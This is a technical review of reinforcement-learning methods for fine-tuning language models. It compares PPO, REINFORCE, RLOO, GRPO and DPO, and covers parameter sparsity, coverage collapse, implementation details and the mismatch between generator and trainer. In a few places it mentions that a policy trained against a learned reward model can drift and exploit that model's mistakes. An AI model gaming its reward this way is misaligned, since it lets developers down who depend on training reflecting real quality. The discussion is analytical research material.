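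To test this, they trained Llama-7B on dialogue using PPO with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, the setting with the most noise and no bias, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased.

That result fits the premise, but a bad critic could also explain it. The lower $\lambda$ is, the more the update relies on the critic's forecasts, so a poorly trained critic would produce the same ordering even if noise were a serious problem. DeepSeek's doubts about the critic's accuracy make this explanation quite plausible. The experiment shows that this particular critic was not worth relying on, but it doesn't rule out that a better one would be.

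Probability is also less concentrated over a whole answer than at a single token. If the top token has a probability of 60% at every step, the model writes the single most likely 60-token answer about 5 times in 100 trillion, so sampled answers still differ from one another. A strong pretrained model provides a reasonable chance that some of them are good, which matters more for REINFORCE than having only a few likely tokens at each step.

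### One score for the whole answer

The next premise is that transitions are deterministic and the reward model scores only the finished answer, so training can treat the whole answer as one action. This simplification is valid under those conditions, but they don't guarantee that training will be efficient.

Chess also has deterministic moves and a single final result, and AlphaZero still gained from predicting the result at every position. Whether such predictions help with text depends on how accurately a network can estimate the quality of a full answer from part of it.

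Ahmadian and colleagues' most direct test compared REINFORCE with what they call the vanilla policy gradient. The vanilla version is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping or importance ratio, so it keeps a learned baseline at every token. They trained Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, on summaries and dialogue, and Llama-7B on dialogue only. GPT-4 compared the models' outputs with reference answers on 1,000 test prompts. On summaries, REINFORCE beat the reference answers 70.7% of the time and the vanilla version beat them 70.4% of the time. On dialogue, the figures were 37.9% and 36.4% for Pythia, and 55.3% and 52.3% for Llama.

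With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of a difference between two such percentages is about 2 points, so any of these gaps could be due to chance. Still, the learned baseline brought no measurable improvement despite the extra computation it required.

### Updates that stay close to the policy

Clipping matters only once the policy has moved away from the version that generated the answers. Ahmadian and colleagues found that, for every combination of model and dataset, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average. Turning off clipping, and then also removing the importance ratio, did not hurt performance and may have improved it slightly.

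The set-up of the 2024 experiment made it likely that clipping would be rare. Training took two gradient steps on each batch, with a learning rate of one in a million, and clipping can act only on the second step. DAPO takes 16 steps on each batch, and the experiment doesn't show that clipping would be as rare there. The premise is true of this cautious way of training, but laboratories can easily train differently.

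### Was PPO well tuned?

Simpler algorithms beat PPO in every comparison. The table gives the win rates as judged by GPT-4, in per cent, and the last column gives the average length of the Llama models' dialogue answers.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama | Tokens per answer, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
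| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE with running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

On summaries, REINFORCE led PPO by 3 points, about one and a half standard errors. RLOO with four answers per prompt led by 10 points, which is well beyond chance, but it required generating more text.

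The largest gap, 32 points between RLOO and PPO on Llama dialogue, is also the most suspicious. PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens. When asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model wrote one sentence saying that stretching can cause soreness or injury, while the RLOO model added an explanation and some advice. GPT-4 judged which response was more helpful, and across the five table rows for models trained with a reward model, the win rate always rises with length. DPO's answers were much longer than RLOO's but won slightly less often, so length was not the only factor. Still, a PPO run that ends in one-sentence replies looks more like a failed run than a fair test of PPO.

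The researchers tried three learning rates for RLOO and only two for PPO. This imbalance probably did little harm, since the lowest rate was on both lists and worked best for every method. A bigger concern is that this rate was at the edge of the range, so the search would have missed a lower one if PPO needed it.

PPO and the vanilla policy gradient differ in $\lambda$, clipping and the importance ratio. Removing clipping and the ratio made almost no difference, so the 20-point gap between them on Llama dialogue is probably due to $\lambda$, and therefore to the critic. This is good evidence that a critic can do damage when its predictions replace the real score, but much weaker evidence about PPO with $\lambda = 1$, which in this set-up is practically the vanilla policy gradient.

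Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study over-optimisation of the reward model or check GPT-4's verdicts against human judgements. They also reported results from the checkpoint with the highest reward. In longer training, an algorithm that raises the reward faster might start exploiting the reward model's mistakes sooner.

### How far training moves a model

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. The models were trained with seven algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO, so some had learned from human preferences and others from checks on their answers. This training left between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters unchanged, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

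They then repeated two training runs, one with DPO and one with an on-policy method called PRIME, freezing every parameter that had not changed the first time. The restricted runs produced models nearly identical to the originals, with average test scores one to three points higher.

The cause seems to be the data more than the algorithm. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own best answers, without a policy gradient, 91% of the parameters stayed the same, compared with only about 7% when they used DPO on text unlike the model's own. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update, separate from PPO's clipping) from GRPO barely changed the share of parameters that stayed the same, which fell from 69.8% to 68.8%. These results support Ahmadian and colleagues' third premise, because they suggest that sampling from the current policy provides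 much of the restraint that PPO's mechanisms were designed to provide.

However, Mukherjee and colleagues' count of unchanged parameters could include small parameters that did change, because they used a fixed threshold of 0.00001. These models store each parameter in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose precision depends on the size of the number. The smallest possible change is about 0.008 for a parameter near 1, but about 0.000008 for one near 0.001, which is below the threshold.

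Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the measurement with a threshold that scales with each parameter. They found that 36% to 92% of parameters were unchanged in models trained on verifiable rewards. The two lowest figures came from long runs on mixed tasks. They also showed that much of the apparent sparsity comes from storing parameters in 16 bits. Training software keeps a more precise running copy, and many updates are too small to appear in the 16-bit version. With a higher learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

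Reinforcement learning therefore changes most parameters very slightly, and rounding hides the smallest changes. Smaller steps may also explain some of the contrast with supervised fine-tuning. Ahmadian and colleagues, for instance, trained the Pythia models with a learning rate 20 times higher in the supervised stage than in reinforcement learning. The effect is still regular enough to be useful. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a system that sends only the changed values from the training machines to the generating ones, which cuts traffic about a hundredfold without losing any information.

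Separate runs also tend to change the same parameters. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from one starting point with different data and algorithms. In a middle layer, the sets of changed parameters overlapped by about 58%, against roughly 43% expected by chance. However, *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that different reinforcement-learning runs move parameters in unrelated directions, whereas supervised runs converge on shared ones. There seem to be many ways to improve a strong starting model with small changes, which may be one reason quite different algorithms succeed.

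How far the model's behaviour moves is what matters for users. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. Scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly fell as the new skill improved, while supervised fine-tuning to the same skill level damaged them. The best predictor of the damage was the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task.

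GRPO and a bare version of REINFORCE that learned only from successes both stayed close to the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that this happens because an on-policy method can only reinforce answers the model already gives, so it tends to find the nearest policy that succeeds. The drift is small even when nothing in the objective limits it.

This explanation depends on the reward having a maximum that a policy can reach. When many policies answer every question correctly, training can stop at the one closest to the starting model. With a reward model, a slightly different answer can always score slightly higher, so the policy can keep drifting after people stop finding its answers better. Shenfeld and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason to drop the KL penalty when the reward checks whether answers are correct, but a poor reason to drop it when training on human preferences.

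### What one score can teach

Another argument for this view compares how much information each kind of training signal provides. In the standard calculation, which Beren (2026) sets out in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, each pretraining token can supply up to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 16 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A pass-or-fail check supplies at most one bit for a complete answer.

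*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 Thinking Machines study led by PPO's inventor John Schulman, compared training a small part of a model with training all of it. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B learned from about 10,000 competition mathematics problems with 32 answers to each. Each answer provided at most one bit of information, for a total of at most 320,000 bits. The researchers froze the original model and trained only a LoRA adapter, which represents the change to each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices. The smallest adapter had 3 million parameters, almost ten times the number of bits, and reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion parameters. The algorithm was a simple policy gradient with an importance ratio and the group's average reward as the baseline.

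With human feedback, the limit applies earlier, to the data used to train the reward model. A reward model can give each answer a finely graded score, but all its information about labellers' preferences, beyond what it gained in pretraining, comes from their comparisons. Ahmadian and colleagues' summarisation data contained 93,000 comparisons, so it held at most 93,000 bits, however many answers the reward model later scored.

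Having little to learn does not mean that a simple algorithm is enough, because even a small amount of information can take many attempts to find. The combination of a six-digit safe contains only 20 bits, but finding it by trial and error takes half a million attempts on average, because each failure rules out only one combination. Attempts at hard prompts also provide little information. Checking an answer gives one bit if the policy succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 bits if it succeeds one time in a hundred.

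Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, makes a similar point when he separates samples per unit of compute from bits per sample. Long answers reduce the samples per unit of compute, and the bits per sample are also low for most of training. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* extends the calculation to tasks that take more than a million tokens, where one pass-or-fail result supplies less than one bit per million tokens.

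Simple methods are workable because the pretrained model has already learned so much. Scarce information alone could equally justify a cleverer algorithm that wastes less of it. In principle, choosing the best of 1,024 approaches that a model can already follow takes only 10 bits, whereas training it to follow a new one would take far more. The bit count therefore supports the view that fine-tuning is an easier problem only if good behaviour is already among the model's likely answers.

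### When good answers become rarer

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, published in November 2026, turns this condition into a quantity. The response coverage of a policy is

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x\,|\,x)}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ is the set of answers to prompt $x$ with the highest possible reward. It is the average number of samples needed to see one of them, so a lower value is better. If a model gives a best answer one time in six, taking the best of 20 samples finds one 97% of the time.

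The paper proves that a policy gradient can fail badly even from such a promising start. Average reward can rise at every step while the best answer becomes rarer. The paper calls this coverage collapse.

A small example shows how this can begin. Suppose one answer gets a reward of 1 and has a probability of 0.2, another gets 0.9 and has a probability of 0.6, and the remaining 0.2 is spread over a great many answers that get nothing. The average reward is 0.74. If each answer has its own parameter, REINFORCE changes that parameter in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage. This product is $0.2 \times 0.26 = 0.052$ for the best answer and $0.6 \times 0.16 = 0.096$ for the second-best. The second-best answer's parameter increases more because the policy samples that answer more often, and the increase is large enough to lower the best answer's probability.

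| | Reward | At the start | After one REINFORCE step | After one exact step with a reset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best answer | 1 | 0.200 | 0.199 | 0.245 |
| Runner-up | 0.9 | 0.600 | 0.603 | 0.665 |
| All others | 0 | 0.200 | 0.197 | 0.090 |
| Average reward | | 0.740 | 0.742 | 0.843 |

(The REINFORCE step uses a learning rate of 0.2. The steps in the last two columns differ in size, so only their directions are comparable.)

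The loss is slight here, and the best answer would recover later. In the problem the paper constructs, the best answer's probability becomes exponentially small, and the policy then spends exponentially many steps on a plateau before recovering. The exponent grows with the accuracy required, doubling when the permitted shortfall in reward drops from 1/64 to 1/256. A baseline doesn't help, because the result holds for exact gradients, which a baseline leaves unchanged. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't help either, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy pulls back only after the best answer has become very rare.

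The remedy is to make the latest policy the new reference in each round and apply a strong KL penalty for moving away from it. The target is the same ideal policy as in Kimi k1.5's squared objective, with $1/\eta$ in place of $\tau$.

A smaller $\eta$ means a stronger penalty. The target multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales, so the best answer gets the largest factor and its share can only grow, as the last column of the table shows for $\eta = 1$. If every round were exact, the shortfall after $t$ rounds would be at most $\log \mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}/(\eta t)$, where $\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model's coverage. With a coverage of 5 and $\eta = 1$, this bound is 0.08 after 20 rounds.

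The two halves of the theory rest on different assumptions. The proof of coverage collapse assumes one invented prompt and a policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer. This shows that collapse can happen, but not how often. In a real model, answers share parameters, so training on a mediocre answer might also raise the probability of the best one, or lower it faster. The researchers expect collapse to persist in practice because their example is so simple, but they demonstrate it only on a version of that example.

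The positive results allow some sharing, but most concern a model whose internal features stay fixed while training adjusts their weights, and they require the true reward to be a weighted sum of the same features. One result, for a version of PPO with clipping, covers more general policies, but it addresses only the number of samples needed and assumes that each round's optimisation succeeds. All of the results treat an answer as a single action, so they don't cover the difficulties of long token sequences or tasks with many steps.

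The theory weakens Ahmadian and colleagues' argument in one respect, since a plain policy gradient is not guaranteed to make use of a good starting point. It still favours simple algorithms, because the remedy needs no critic or search, and the paper finds it already present in DeepSeek's and Moonshot's training procedures. In the theory, clipping limits how many samples training needs when importance ratios grow large, a narrower role than PPO's inventors intended.

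Resets are harder to justify with human feedback, because the theory assumes that $r$ is the reward one really wants. With a learned reward model, a fixed reference also keeps the policy near the kind of answers the model scores reliably, and repeated resets would let the policy move any distance away from them. Resets are therefore safer to recommend for training on checks than for the kind of training that Ahmadian and colleagues studied.

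### Long reasoning and stale samples

Ahmadian and colleagues limited their models to a context of 512 tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, gives the best evidence on whether the advantage of starting from a strong pretrained model carries over to long mathematical reasoning. The team compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained on verifiable rewards, one with GRPO and one with DAPO. On the same text, the GRPO version's next-token probabilities barely differed from the base model's at more than 98% of positions, and the DAPO version's at more than 83%.

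The team then had the base model write solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME competition, but took the next token from the GRPO model wherever the two disagreed strongly. Replacing 38 tokens per solution, about 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, which matched the GRPO model. In the opposite experiment, just 29 tokens from the base model brought the GRPO model's accuracy back down to 8%. DAPO had produced a much larger gain, to over 44%, and recovering it took 280 replacements, or 8% of the tokens.

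Even at positions where the two models differed, training mostly promoted tokens that the base model already ranked highly. The trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for GRPO. The premise that training starts from a sensible policy is therefore well supported for long reasoning, at least on problems that the base model can sometimes solve.

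The premise that an answer can be credited as a whole has weaker support. If a few dozen tokens decide the outcome, giving a thousand tokens the same credit is wasteful, but only partly, because the gradient of a token's log-probability shrinks as the token becomes certain. For a token with a probability of 0.99, the gradient with respect to its logit is 0.01, compared with 0.5 for an even choice. The positions that training left unchanged were mostly ones where the model was already confident, so starting from a strong model concentrates much of the update on positions where the model is uncertain. But a long solution contains many such positions, and a single score cannot separate the good choices from the bad ones. Ahmadian and colleagues found that per-token baselines gain nothing, but their answers were about 50 tokens long, and there is little reason to extend the finding to answers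 of several thousand.

The assumption most likely to fail is that updates are small and fresh. It depends on how many gradient steps a laboratory takes on each batch and how old the answers are by then, and both tend to increase when generation takes a lot of compute. In that setting, clipping affects the outcome. The Qwen Pilot Team compared two 7-billion-parameter models trained with DAPO, using upper clipping limits of 1.2 and 1.28. Training with the 1.2 limit changed fewer positions but produced larger changes at the most affected ones.

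Even a batch the policy has just generated may be slightly off-policy, because of the mismatch between generation and training software that Moonshot reported for K2.5. Thinking Machines used neither a critic nor clipping in its mathematics experiments, but kept the importance ratio to correct for this mismatch.

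## The view that engineering and infrastructure decide the outcome

Another explanation for the dominance of simple algorithms is that the choice of algorithm matters less than the code and machines that run it. If so, an elaborate method offers a laboratory little benefit and has considerable drawbacks, because every extra component needs memory, tuning and debugging. The first evidence for this view came from simulated robots. Years later, researchers blamed rounding errors for the collapse of a language model's training.

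### One algorithm, several results

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran the same TRPO program ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, changing only the random seed. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, with a p-value of 0.0016. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so the p-value overstates how unusual such a split is. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep reinforcement-learning paper Henderson and colleagues had reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

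Different implementations of the same algorithm gave even more varied results. With the same settings, the original TRPO code got an average return of 1,939 on HalfCheetah, the rllab research library got 834, and OpenAI's Baselines library got 205. Schulman and colleagues had used the Baselines version of TRPO in their paper on PPO. The Baselines version of PPO got 2,201, more than ten times the Baselines result for TRPO but within the margin of error of the original TRPO code's result.

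Settings mattered just as much. When Henderson and colleagues enlarged PPO's policy network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300, its return on a hopping task fell from 2,790 to 61. Updates to the larger network moved the policy more than 33 times as far, measured by KL divergence, so the old learning rate and clipping limit were probably no longer suitable.

### What made PPO better than TRPO

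*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) identifies nine features in OpenAI's PPO code that the PPO paper mentioned only in passing or not at all. For example, the code divided rewards by a running standard deviation, normalised the agent's observations, initialised the networks in an unusual way, lowered the learning rate during training, and limited how far the critic's predictions could move in one update. Most of these features work with any policy-gradient method, so Engstrom and colleagues could remove them from PPO and add them to TRPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each result in the table.

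| Algorithm | Extra features | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without clipping | Yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Comparing the published programs would mean comparing PPO with the extra features to TRPO without them, and PPO would score much higher on all three tasks. When neither algorithm has the features, they perform almost equally on Walker and Hopper.

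Clipping, PPO's best-known feature, contributed little. It can't limit the first gradient step on a batch, and the size of that step depends on the learning rate. The largest probability ratios between the new and old policies regularly exceeded the clipping limit. PPO without clipping came close to full PPO on Hopper and Humanoid, though it scored 13% lower on Walker.

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the extra features matter more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. The Hopper results support this well, but the Humanoid results are less clear. On Humanoid, TRPO beat PPO by 224 points when both had the features, whereas adding the features to PPO gained only 132. Part of TRPO's lead may be due to the researchers searching for the best combination of features for TRPO but giving PPO the standard set.

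### Details in training from human feedback

Shengyi Huang helped compile a list of 37 implementation details of PPO for games and simulated robots, and later worked with others on a similar list for language models. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) list 25 details they needed to reproduce OpenAI's early work on summaries. Only six concern the PPO stage, and most of the others concern preparing text and training the reward model.

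Some small implementation details have large effects. Many programs use the same token to mark the end of an answer and to fill unused space in a batch. Training ignores the filler, so it ignores the end marker too, and the model never learns to stop. The reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the end marker, so a summary that never ends has no valid score, and Huang and colleagues give it a fixed −1. They also switch off dropout, which would give the same text different probabilities each time and so distort the importance ratio.

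With all this in place, GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human ones nearly 80% of the time. The same code did not always work with a 1-billion-parameter model. Two runs drifted far from the starting model and earned higher rewards than the others, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. One of those models had begun to write without spaces between words.

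In *Lecture 4*, Lambert describes the hardest bugs as silent ones, where training runs normally but the model learns the wrong thing. A program might attach the reward to the last position in a padded row instead of the last token of the answer, or include the prompt in the loss. PPO has more places for such mistakes than GRPO because it also trains a critic. A team that can't tell whether a poor result comes from the algorithm or a bug has a good reason to prefer the method with fewer parts.

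Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, measured how much a few such details affect PPO's performance. They started with a basic version that used batches of 64, then normalised the advantages, enlarged the batches, and let the reference model slowly follow the policy instead of staying frozen, adding one change at a time. On dialogue, they trained Llama 2 7B with a reward model learned from human preferences and used a separate reward model for evaluation. On programming, they trained Code Llama 34B with a reward of 10 for code that passed every test and 0 otherwise.

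| Version | Dialogue score | Introductory programming problems solved in 5 attempts | Contest problems solved in 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

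On dialogue, basic PPO raised the score by 0.174, and the three changes added only 0.012. On programming, basic PPO made the model much worse, but PPO with the changes made it clearly better.

Tuning also reversed the comparison with DPO on programming. Xu and colleagues tested an iterative form of DPO, which labels the model's own answers, and it solved 34.2% of the introductory problems, far more than basic PPO but far fewer than tuned PPO. A team that tested only basic PPO would therefore have concluded that iterative DPO was better. On dialogue, even basic PPO scored higher than ordinary DPO (0.611) and iterative DPO (0.678). The study's evidence that tuning matters therefore comes mainly from tasks with checkable answers, and is weaker for human feedback.

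DPO may not have had a fair test. After training with ordinary DPO on contest problems, the model wrote meaningless fragments and solved nothing, which looks like a failed run. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, PPO appeared to fail, and the model ended up giving one-sentence replies. Each team got good results from the method it favoured and poor results from the rival method, as one would expect if careful tuning matters more than the choice of algorithm.

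### Memory and time

Xu and colleagues got better results with larger batches, and Lambert considers them one of the easiest ways to stabilise training from human feedback, because averaging over more answers reduces the noise in the gradient. But the model has to generate those answers during training, so hardware and software limit how large a batch a team can use.

Memory is the simpler constraint. Training a large model typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The weight and its gradient take two bytes each, and the other twelve hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages for the optimiser. A critic as large as a 70-billion-parameter policy therefore adds about 1.1 terabytes, enough to fill fourteen 80-gigabyte processors. The reference model is the same size, but because it is frozen it needs only its weights, which take 140 gigabytes.

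In Lambert's example of a 7-billion-parameter model, the weights of PPO's four models take about 14 gigabytes each, or 56 in total. If the policy and the critic each take 16 bytes per parameter, the total rises to 252 gigabytes, 112 of them for the critic.

Generating an answer tends to take longer than training on it, because each new token requires another pass through the network, whereas the trainer can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. Suppose generation takes 80% of each training step and everything else takes 20%. Halving the generation time would shorten the step by 40%, while an algorithm that eliminated all the other time would shorten it by only 20%. Dropping the critic therefore frees a lot of memory but saves little time, unless the generators can use that memory to write more answers at once.

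These figures don't automatically favour simple algorithms. When generation takes most of the time, it can be worth spending more computation on learning from each answer, as it was for robots that gathered experience slowly. If a critic doubled the time for everything except generation, each step would take 20% longer, but training would still finish sooner if it needed at least 17% fewer steps. The extra time is therefore a good reason to drop a critic that doesn't improve learning, but not a reason to stop looking for a better one.

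### How a training system works

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of these systems. After each round of generating, scoring and updating, the system copies the new weights to the generators and starts again.

In large systems the generators and the trainer are usually separate programs, because a generator needs to produce many tokens quickly, whereas a trainer needs memory for gradients and optimiser data. They may run on different machines or take turns on the same ones. For a 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, each transfer of updated weights sends 140 gigabytes to every copy of the generator, unless the system sends only the values that changed, as SparseRL-Sync does.

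In the simplest schedule, called synchronous, the trainer waits until every answer in the batch is finished, so a few very long answers can hold up everything else. If a machine writes eight answers at once, seven of 2,000 tokens and one of 16,000, it works on a single answer for the last 14,000 tokens and uses only 23% of its capacity over the whole period. Reasoning models make this worse because their answers vary so much in length.

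An asynchronous system avoids the wait by having the generators keep producing answers while the trainer updates the policy. The generators load new weights when these are ready, sometimes in the middle of an answer. But the trainer then learns from answers that an older policy generated. All 14 training frameworks in Zhang and colleagues' comparison include some mechanism for keeping the generating policy and the trained policy consistent.

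### How stale can the answers be?

An answer's staleness is the number of updates the policy has received since generating it. Answers can also become stale in a synchronous system, if it generates a large batch and then makes many updates on it. Standard GRPO typically makes about four updates for each round of generation, so a run of 4,096 updates switches between generating and training 1,024 times. μ-GRPO, the version in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026), makes 1,024 updates per round, so the same run needs only four rounds.

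On average across five language models, μ-GRPO cut generation time by a factor of 1.82 and total training time by a factor of 1.53. Its average accuracy matched or exceeded that of standard GRPO on four of the five. In the best case, a 7-billion-parameter model reached standard GRPO's accuracy 2.2 times as fast. If all the saving came from generation, these averages imply that generation took about 77% of the original training time, close to the 80% assumed above. The rewards came from checking answers to mathematics problems.

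The saving depended on changing the algorithm. With the usual clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, more and more tokens fell outside the range as the policy diverged from the one that had generated the answers, and accuracy levelled off early. When Tian and colleagues widened the range to 0–5, the policy learned quickly and then collapsed.

They traced the collapse to answers with a negative advantage. Repeated updates had made some tokens in these answers less than a ten-thousandth as likely as before. Removing those tokens from the update did not help, but removing the tokens that followed them did. Suppose one token's ratio has fallen to 0.00005 and a later token's ratio is 0.9. A correct weight for the later token would also account for the change in the probability of reaching it, giving 0.00005 × 0.9 = 0.000045. GRPO uses only the later token's own ratio, 0.9, so it keeps lowering the probability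 of text that follows something the policy would almost never write.

μ-GRPO ignores the whole of any negative-advantage answer that contains such a token. This simple filter makes 1,024 updates per round workable, which shows that an algorithm can determine how much a system gains from its hardware.

### Why two programs disagree about one model

Fresh answers can be slightly off-policy too, because the generator and the trainer often compute different probabilities for the same text. This training-inference mismatch has two main causes.

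The programs may perform the same operation in different ways, because code written for fast generation often can't compute gradients. Computers also round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. Just above 256, the 16-bit bfloat16 format can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Real programs usually keep running sums in a more precise format, so their errors are smaller, but the errors accumulate through dozens of layers. The order of addition can change with the number of answers in a batch, so even a single program may give different results for the same text in different batches.

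Huang and colleagues had seen a harmless version of this when they generated and trained with the same library. Adding filler to the left of a prompt instead of the right changed the average reward by only 0.0005. Separate programs for generation and training can differ much more. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model solving a competition problem. After the words "The problem states", the generator assigned a higher probability to "that", while the trainer assigned a higher probability to a colon and a line break. Average differences were small in the paper's training runs, but the largest difference in log-probability was sometimes close to 1, which means one program gave a token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

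Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse. At each layer, a router scores a set of small networks, called experts, and runs only those with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one runs, and every later layer then receives a different input. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a dense model, which always runs the whole network, with a mixture-of-experts model. The differences between the two programs stayed small in the dense model, as expected from rounding, but were occasionally very large in the mixture-of-experts model. These large differences became more common as the programs chose different experts at more layers.

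### From rounding errors to collapse

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* tests whether mismatch alone can ruin training. It introduces VeXact, a generator that gives exactly the same probabilities as the trainer because it uses the same model code and always adds numbers in the same order. The paper compares VeXact with vLLM, a widely used generator, in runs that were otherwise alike.

Researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics with REINFORCE, using vLLM in one run and VeXact in another. The vLLM run improved until about step 280, then deteriorated, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition fell from 29% to 7%. The VeXact run kept improving and reached 53%.

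GRPO did not escape the problem in tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its importance ratio needs the old policy's probability for each token, and a program can obtain this in either of two ways:

- It can recompute the probability with the trainer. The ratio then starts at exactly 1, but the number in the denominator isn't the probability with which the generator chose the token. In the experiment the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped almost to zero after about 1,665 steps.
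- It can keep the generator's own figure. The denominator is then right, but the optimiser still adjusts the trainer's probabilities, and the generator may not change in the same way. The reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there.

With VeXact the reward remained around 0.93. Further runs with other seeds, another dataset and a Llama model pointed the same way.

Ordinary monitoring could have missed the first of these failures. For the first 700 steps, the usual estimates of KL divergence looked almost the same as in the healthy run, although the reward was already falling. A team might well have blamed the learning rate or the algorithm.

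All these experiments used mathematics problems with checkable answers. The mismatch arises before anything scores the answer, so it must also affect training from human feedback. But the effect could be much smaller there, especially if answers are short and the same library both generates them and trains the model, as in Huang and colleagues' work.

### Comparing the repairs

Using more precise numbers is one way to reduce the mismatch. The 16-bit format FP16 has three more bits of precision than bfloat16, which makes its rounding steps eight times finer, but it covers a narrower range of values. In 2025, Qi and colleagues proposed using FP16 throughout training and found that it made training more stable. While training M1, MiniMax traced most of the mismatch to the output layer, which converts the network's final state into a score for each token, and switched only that layer to 32-bit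 precision. The two sets of probabilities then agreed much better, and the reward, which had failed to grow, began to rise. In the later ScaleRL experiments, this change also raised the level at which performance stopped improving.

An exact-match generator such as VeXact removes the mismatch, but fixing the order of every addition rules out some of the methods that make generation fast. DeepSeek wrote special code for V4 to recover part of that speed. Another option for mixture-of-experts models is routing replay, in which the trainer uses the experts that the generator chose.

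Other repairs leave the mismatch in place and correct the update. The obvious correction is an importance ratio, the trainer's probability for a token divided by the generator's. Yu and colleagues show why this is riskier than it sounds. If $p$ is the trainer's probability, the ratio is

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token. If $\varepsilon = 2$ and the trainer gives the token a probability of 0.99, the ratio is only 1.06. With a probability of 0.3, the same $\varepsilon$ gives a ratio of 5.5. A few large differences on uncertain tokens can then dominate a batch. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, the researchers' upper bound on the noise was more than 20 times as high with the exact correction as with none.

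Most methods therefore limit the ratio. Truncated importance sampling caps it at a fixed value, here 2. IcePop ignores any token whose ratio falls outside a fixed range. Yu and colleagues' method, calibrated importance sampling, caps the ratio at about $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, so the cap tightens as the model's confidence in a token rises.

They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics with GRPO and different repairs, and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy over three seeds, in per cent.

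| Repair | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
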